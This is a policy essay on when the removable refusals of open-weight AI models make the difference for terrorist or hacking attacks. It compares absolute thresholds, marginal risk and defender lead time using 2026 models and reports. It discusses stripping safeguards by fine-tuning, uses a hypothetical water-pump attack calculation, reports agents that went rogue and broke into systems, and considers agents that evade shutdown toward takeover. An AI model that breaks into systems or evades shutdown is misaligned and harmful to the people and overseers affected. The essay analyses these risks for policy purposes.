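Alexander takes most seriously the objection that attempts are rare and AI is improving fast. Suppose serious attempts come once every five years on average, and models take two years to go from doubling an attack's effect to multiplying it a thousandfold. The chance of even one attempt in those two years is about 33%. Alexander replies that AI will also make attempts more common. If it makes them ten times as common, the chance rises to 98%. But if only one in ten of those attempts does any visible harm, the chance of a warning falls back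 to 33%.

Investigators would also have to discover that AI had helped, which is hard if the attacker ran a downloaded model privately.

Alexander's fallback is that hacking will get people's attention even if bioterrorism doesn't. The events of 2026 are a partial test of this and so far count somewhat against him. The Hugging Face break-in and Black October got plenty of attention, but Amazon still released an open-weight model on 1 December. He might answer that neither was bad enough. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026) is an attempt to draw lessons before the first major attack. It makes nine testable predictions about how that attack might happen and which mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might lead to it.

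Even a clear warning would help only with models that had not yet been released, so a ban would have to take effect before anyone published a model that makes attacks a thousand times as deadly. If that model comes two years after one that makes attacks twice as deadly, and an attacker needs a year to prepare with the earlier model, governments have the remaining year to find out what happened, agree on a ban and persuade other countries to join it.

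## The capability level at which removable refusals become decisive

A government that wants to ban dangerous open-weight models has to decide how capable a model must be before the ban applies. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* argues that a model's capability sets the upper limit of the threat, and that its willingness to cooperate is the critical variable within that limit. The argument fits closed models, because their developers can test refusals and improve them between releases. But anyone who has the weights of an open-weight model can remove its refusals, so only its capability limits the threat.

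Removable refusals are decisive when an open-weight model without refusals lets people cause mass harm when they would have failed with every other source of help, including search engines, hired experts, closed models and older open-weight models. They are not decisive if the model saves a terrorist six months but the terrorist would have succeeded anyway.

The level also depends on how much harm counts as mass harm. In an interview with Pazzanese, *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), Casper defines a major AI-enabled terrorist event as one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Some laws on frontier AI use the same figures. A hacking agent could plausibly destroy a billion dollars' worth of data long before any agent could help kill a million people, so removable refusals might become decisive for harm at Casper's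 minimum at a much lower capability level than for a catastrophe that kills a million.

### Four conditions

For an open-weight model to turn a failed attack into a successful one, four things have to be true:

- The model removes the scarcest step, meaning the one that was stopping the attacker.
- Equally able closed models are effectively guarded, so the attacker couldn't have used one of those instead.
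- Defences have not caught up with what the model can do.
- Some willing person can run it.

The scarcest skill in an attack often gets less attention than finding and exploiting software flaws. In July 2026 a hacker wiped Romania's entire land registry, including the backups, and halted the country's property market. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that the hacker had logged in with valid credentials. This attacker therefore didn't need a model that writes exploits. Uren also describes Scattered Spider, a group of mostly young hackers whom the US Justice Department links to more than 100 break-ins and over $100 million in ransoms. Security firms thought that two to four people chose the targets and assembled the teams, and that a key skill was talking IT support staff into resetting passwords. An agent that could do those jobs might help such a group more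 than one that finds new flaws in browsers.

As closed models become better guarded, an equally capable open-weight model makes more of a difference, because attackers have fewer alternatives. Of the closed models that are capable enough, only the worst-guarded matters, since attackers can choose which one to use. One company that guards its closed model poorly can therefore make everyone else's open-weight releases appear to add little risk.

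*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that the misuse risk from the largest open-weight models comes mainly from well-resourced groups, because running and fine-tuning them takes expensive hardware and expertise. This holds for anyone who insists on running Kimi K3.1 Pro privately, but it holds less well more generally, because Muse Spark Open runs on two desktop machines and online services sell access to refusal-free models.

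Some groups willing to do harm already use AI. Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, reports that the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram has built it into combat and daily operations. This falls far short of using AI to cause a catastrophe. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that the effect on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses.

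### An example with water pumps

Suppose 50 people a year want to cut off water to several cities for long enough to kill many residents. They can break into the utilities' office networks, but they don't understand the control systems that run the pumps, so they fail. Then someone publishes a model that doesn't refuse. One in five of these people can run it, and with its help, three in ten of those get past the control systems. Four in five of the people it helps couldn't have got that help elsewhere, and half of them attack utilities that haven't prepared. The model then adds 50 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.2 successful attacks a year.

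All these figures are invented. The table shows what happens when one of them changes and the others stay the same.

| What is different | Figure that changes | Attacks the model adds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 1.2 a year |
| The model is good at break-ins but not at control systems | 0.3 becomes 0.003 | One every 83 years |
| A closed model gives the same help to almost anyone who rewords the request | 0.8 becomes 0.04 | One every 17 years |
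| Utilities fit manual controls that work without computers | 0.5 becomes 0.01 | One every 42 years |
| Running the model takes a data centre | 0.2 becomes 0.002 | One every 83 years |

When a closed model gives the same help, the open-weight model is no longer decisive. The attackers use the closed model instead, and more of them succeed because all 50 can open an account, while only ten could run the weights. A finding that an open-weight model adds little can therefore mean either that the danger is small or that it already exists through closed models.

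The conditions can also weaken together. If each of the four fractions were half as large, the model would add one attack every 13 years. Increases also compound, so modest changes in hardware prices, model skill and closed-model safeguards could, combined, move a model from nearly harmless to decisive.

Estimating this product would be the ideal way to set the level, but nobody has good figures for any of the factors. Developers and governments have used simpler rules instead.

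### A fixed level of ability

OpenAI's "High" level is an absolute threshold, which depends on what a model can do regardless of what other models can do. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety policy, a model reached "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help novices with a basic technical background create a known biological or chemical threat. It reached "High" in hacking if it removed bottlenecks to large-scale operations, for example by automatically finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice. OpenAI measured the help in biology against the tools available in 2021, so the spread of chatbots since then can't make a new model seem safer.

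Governments have sometimes used the amount of computation in a model's training as a proxy for its capability. Toh and Jain cite the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, and a 2023 US executive order, which set a reporting threshold at 10^26. A developer can work out the amount of computation before training starts. But the same amount produces a more capable model each year, so a dangerous model could eventually fall below these thresholds.

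A developer can apply an absolute threshold without guessing what its rivals will do. The main difficulty is telling when a model has crossed it. Anthropic and OpenAI added biological safeguards in 2025 as a precaution. If they were too cautious, some customers got unnecessary refusals. An open-weight developer can't add comparable safeguards, so if it is too cautious, it gives up the release altogether. This much larger loss gives it a reason to conclude from doubtful results that its model is below the threshold.

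An absolute threshold also does not account for what attackers can already get. If a rival has published an equally capable model, holding back a second one prevents very little.

### Marginal risk and the ratchet

Sayash Kapoor and colleagues addressed that problem in 2024 with a method for assessing marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what existing tools allow. The assessor first names a specific threat, then works out how large it is without open models and how well existing defences handle it. The assessor then gathers evidence of how much open models add to the threat and how easily defenders could cope with the addition, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. They found that the research of the time was insufficient to measure marginal risk for most kinds of misuse. Many studies had shown that a model would supply dangerous information but had not checked whether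 a search engine would too.

Judging a release by the risk it adds to existing tools is close to the definition of decisive, because both depend on what would have happened otherwise. The usual objection is that each release becomes part of the existing tools, which makes the next one easier to justify. Suppose a government allows any open-weight model that raises the expected number of successful attacks by no more than a quarter. After ten releases, each within the rule, the expected number could be about nine times as high (1.25^10 ≈ 9.3). GLM-5.2, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro all came out between June and early November 2026, and at that pace ten releases would take little more than a year.

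The reply is that the comparison is still right for each decision. If the rate was one attack a decade at the start, it would be 7.5 after nine releases and 9.3 after ten. A developer that holds back the tenth model prevents 1.9 attacks a decade, but not the 6.5 that the earlier models added, because nobody can recall those models. Judging the tenth model by the whole increase would overstate what holding it back achieves.

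I find no flaw in that reply as far as one developer is concerned.

Judging a release by the risk it adds beyond other models fails when several developers do it at once. Suppose three companies each have an equally dangerous model ready. Each reasons that its release will add no danger if the other two go ahead, so all three release their models, even though they could have avoided the danger by all holding back. Meta and Reflection AI reasoned partly this way when they compared their new models with open-weight models already available.

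Measuring increases from a fixed date would keep them from accumulating without limit. A government could, for instance, allow no more than a doubling since 2025, which would permit three releases that each raise the previous level by 25%, but not a fourth such release. The limit would work only if it bound everyone who can publish such a model, including companies in other countries. Centre for Future Generations' *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* makes a related criticism of a release decision that rested on a company's internal framework, which it calls "a moving target". DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks, without comparable evaluations.

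### Time for defenders to prepare

Developers can also delay a release until defenders have had time to prepare for the model's capabilities. This period starts when defenders first get access to an equally capable closed model, or at least a useful warning about it. The release is acceptable if defenders can fix the important weaknesses before the weights come out.

For GLM-5.3, defenders had 143 days, from 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, to 28 August, when Z.ai published the weights. If a fix was ready on the first day, a browser that updates every week would have received it in time, but a hospital scanner that gets one update a year, on a random date, would have had a 39% chance. Whether 143 days is enough therefore depends on which targets matter, and someone who wants to cause mass harm will look for those that update slowly.

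Elapsed time is also a poor measure if nobody uses the time to prepare. The American rules on DNA screening, for example, were still awaiting revision a year after Anthropic's and OpenAI's biological warnings. A sensible rule would therefore require evidence that the defences have improved.

This approach needs a minimum capability threshold, because on its own it would hold back any open-weight model that reached the frontier first, even a harmless one. Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed models for a few weeks in 2024, but defenders had little to prepare for.

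### How gpt-oss and GLM-5.3 fare

The rules agree about one of these models and disagree about the other.

| Rule | gpt-oss (August 2025) | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute threshold | Release: below "High" in OpenAI's tests | Hold back: builds working browser exploits by itself |
| Marginal risk, compared with open-weight models | Release: at most a slight gain in biology | Hold back: a large gain in hacking |
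| Marginal risk, compared with closed models | Release: weaker than o3 | Depends on how well the closed models are guarded |
| Time for defenders | Release: little new to prepare for | Release for browsers, hold back for hospitals |

Gpt-oss passes every rule because it could do little that attackers couldn't already do. When a model is weak enough, the developer's choice of rule hardly matters.

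The result for GLM-5.3 depends on which rule is used. OpenAI never classified the model, but the model's Firefox exploits seem to fit OpenAI's 2025 description of "High" hacking capability. The model was also a big step up from the open-weight models of July. Compared with closed models, it added little if an attacker could get the same exploits from one of them by rewording a request, but a great deal if their safeguards held. Claude's safeguards held in Anthropic's tests, but Anthropic can't vouch for every other company's model.

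The ratchet also applies here. A model with GLM-5.3's hacking skills would have failed the comparison with open-weight models in July but passed it in September, because GLM-5.3 itself was available by then.

In the first two months after GLM-5.3's release, software companies had plenty of extra work, but there was no mass harm. An absolute threshold that GLM-5.3 crosses is therefore well below the decisive level for a catastrophe. Such a threshold can still be reasonable, because a developer can't undo a release and may want some margin. But a model can reach "High" in hacking without being able to help someone kill thousands. GLM-5.3 made exploits easy to produce, but getting exploits was not the main obstacle to causing mass deaths.

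### An expert, a novice and an agent on its own

Skilled attackers need the least help from a model. An experienced biologist may lack one technique, and an experienced hacker may be short of time. *AI and Biological Risk*, a forecast from before late 2025, judged that AI could already help experts acquire and use biological weapons, but not do the research needed for new ones. But a model is rarely decisive for experts, because many of them could have managed without it or hired a colleague. It matters most for the few who lack exactly one thing and can't ask anyone about it without arousing suspicion, and they are the most likely to complete an attack.

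A novice needs a much more capable model, one that can infer the person's actual goal, correct bad questions, and diagnose a failure from a vague description. Under the same forecast, AI would help novices with biological weapons by late 2025, but the Active Site laboratory trial provides little evidence for that date.

That trial also suggests a way to set the level for novices. If a similar trial with a refusal-free open-weight model found the difference that Active Site had planned for, about 40% against 19%, it would be strong evidence that a lack of advice was no longer the main obstacle. No published trial has tested the open-weight models of late 2026 this way, so they could be above or below that level. In hacking, novices are already past the equivalent level for ordinary break-ins, as the man in Addis Ababa showed with closed models, but not for shutting down a country's hospitals.

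An agent that pursues human extinction unaided needs far more ability than either. It must earn or steal money, keep itself running, hide, get people or machines to do physical work, and keep going while governments and other AI systems try to stop it. Toh and Jain rank AI systems by autonomy from 0 (only answers prompts) to 4 (can acquire resources, start other agents or change its own deployment). An attacker can give almost any open-weight model level-4 permissions by choosing a suitable harness. ChaosGPT had some of these permissions in 2023, when it started a second agent. But an agent with permission to acquire resources may still be unable to acquire them.

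A rough benchmark is Bostrom's imagined weapon, which would take a semi-skilled team of five a year to build, or about 10,000 hours of work. GPT-6 Astra has an estimated horizon of 40 hours. Under Hamilton's formula for how success falls with task length, an agent with that horizon would have less than a one in 100 million chance of finishing such a project. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the best closed models would have a 6% chance by about April 2028 and an even chance by about April 2029. Open-weight models would follow four to seven months later.

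These dates are more an illustration than a forecast. METR's horizons come from software tasks, and a project in the physical world would probably be harder. Hamilton's formula is also unreliable this far from the data. On the other hand, many agents could work in parallel, and each new model might speed up development of the next.

Agents have already shown some of the abilities on the list. According to Pazzanese, agents from four American developers, including OpenAI and Google, went rogue in 2026 and broke into hundreds of company and government systems. Breaking in without human guidance is therefore no longer the obstacle. Nobody has shown an agent that can survive for months against people trying to shut it down, let alone one that could kill everybody.

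Closed models would probably be able to do that several months before an open-weight agent could. Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that if those closed models are aligned, meaning they reliably do what people want, they can use those months to warn people and prepare defences. If they aren't aligned, the disaster may start with them, and open weights make little difference. He also notes that people who download a model can use it but can't build a better one, because that takes huge amounts of computing. This is less reassuring if agents learn to improve models with far less computing.

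*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* also treats a takeover by AI systems that can automate all human cognitive work as a greater worry than biological and similar weapons built with help from open-weight models. Both arguments imply that removing refusals matters more for how models could help human attackers than for whether an agent acting alone could cause extinction, at least while open-weight models trail the most capable ones.

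### Who draws the line where

The American government came close to setting out a marginal-risk position in 2024. *Public Safety*, part of a report by NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, warned that published weights could let more people use and extend dangerous abilities, and that users could remove the safety features. According to Toh and Jain, the report still concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions. It recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor models and act as they improved.

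President Trump rescinded the 2023 order, including its reporting rules, in January 2025, and in mid-2025 the federal government had only voluntary guidance that could apply to open weights, according to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025). A June 2026 executive order directed agencies to set a cyber threshold for "covered frontier models," the Combating Terrorism Center reports, and this threshold would be absolute.

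The pressure on Chinese developers has instead been about distillation. Uren reports that in July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science policy director, accused Moonshot of covertly distilling American models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions were "on the table". A rule against distillation is a poor substitute for a rule about capability, because it would hold back a harmless model trained on stolen outputs but allow a dangerous one developed honestly. Uren also reported that Beijing was considering export controls and expected the period of frequent, highly capable releases to end, but Kimi K3.1 Pro shows that it had not ended by December.

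Alexander quotes Anthropic as supporting open-weight models "that don't have dangerous capabilities". Alexander finds this ambiguous because the industry expected open-weight models to have dangerous hacking skills within a year. But Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview and found GLM-5.3 about as good at building browser exploits, so it would probably consider GLM-5.3's capabilities dangerous.

The signatories of the July letter for open weights defend them by comparison with closed models, which people can also breach and misuse. This argument is strongest while at least one capable closed model is poorly guarded, and it would weaken if all capable closed models became secure. OpenAI signed the letter but uses an absolute threshold for its own releases, so a developer can support open weights in general and still hold back particular models. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes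 a second letter from the same summer that called for controlling the pace of AI development. A slower pace would delay reaching the decisive capability level but would not establish what that level is.

Henry Papadatos of SaferAI puts more weight on slow defenders such as hospitals. He didn't attach a capability level to that concern, but it fits a rule based on how long the slowest important targets need to defend themselves.

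In Interconnects, Lambert makes his possible red line depend on three questions he wants answered first: whether open models really keep pace in hacking, how much restricted models such as Mythos help defenders, and, if they help little, how to monitor or regulate specific skills. He objects to treating hacking skill as a reason to oppose open-weight models in general. He also opposes a national ban because another country would then build the leading open models and shape the technology. He thinks strong open models make the danger easier to assess, since outsiders can study them.

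On the question of pace, he expected in April that the best open models would fall further behind closed ones in general ability. By the middle of the year, in *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), he was surprised that the closed models' lead had not grown, given how much more computing power their developers had. If restricted access also turns out to help defenders little, his own conditions would favour regulating hacking skills in open-weight models.

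Alexander expects a small disaster to bring a ban on open weights, and he would let that event determine when restrictions begin. He thinks fighting for a ban beforehand would use up all the political influence of people worried about AI takeover and still fail. He is willing to support policies that are good for other reasons and happen to restrict open weights, as long as their supporters admit that they do. He also sees a benefit in waiting, because people who can own their AI outright may depend less on a few companies in an economy built around AI.

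Özcan and colleagues argue that the absence of a catastrophe so far is not evidence of safety, and that developers should open a model only when credible evidence shows they can manage its risks. They note that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Toh and Jain propose a more specific version with three tiers of access. A system goes into the highest tier indicated by its capability, autonomy, field or intended use, and nobody may publish the weights of a top-tier system. Regulators would also check whether its safeguards survive hostile fine-tuning. Ordinary refusals don't survive it, so that check would leave little room for publishing a highly capable model.

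### What Casper and colleagues predict

Casper, Kamachee and colleagues end their October 2026 pre-mortem for the Belfer Center with nine falsifiable predictions about the first major AI-enabled attack. Describing the part about open weights, Casper told Pazzanese that a very large AI-enabled terrorist attack will probably involve either an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded closed model at the frontier.

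The prediction fits the conditions under which removable refusals are decisive, because an attacker who needs a capable and compliant model can find one only in those two places. It is also fairly easy to satisfy. It mainly rules out the use of a well-safeguarded closed model, and after an attack people might call almost any closed model that had helped poorly safeguarded. To make the prediction harder to satisfy, someone would need to rate the closed models' safeguards before the attack.

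Even a correct prediction wouldn't show that open weights had been decisive, because many terrorist attacks carried out without AI have killed more than 50 people. Investigators would need to know which step the model had helped with, whether the attacker had tried other models and failed, and whether the copy the attacker used had had its refusals removed.
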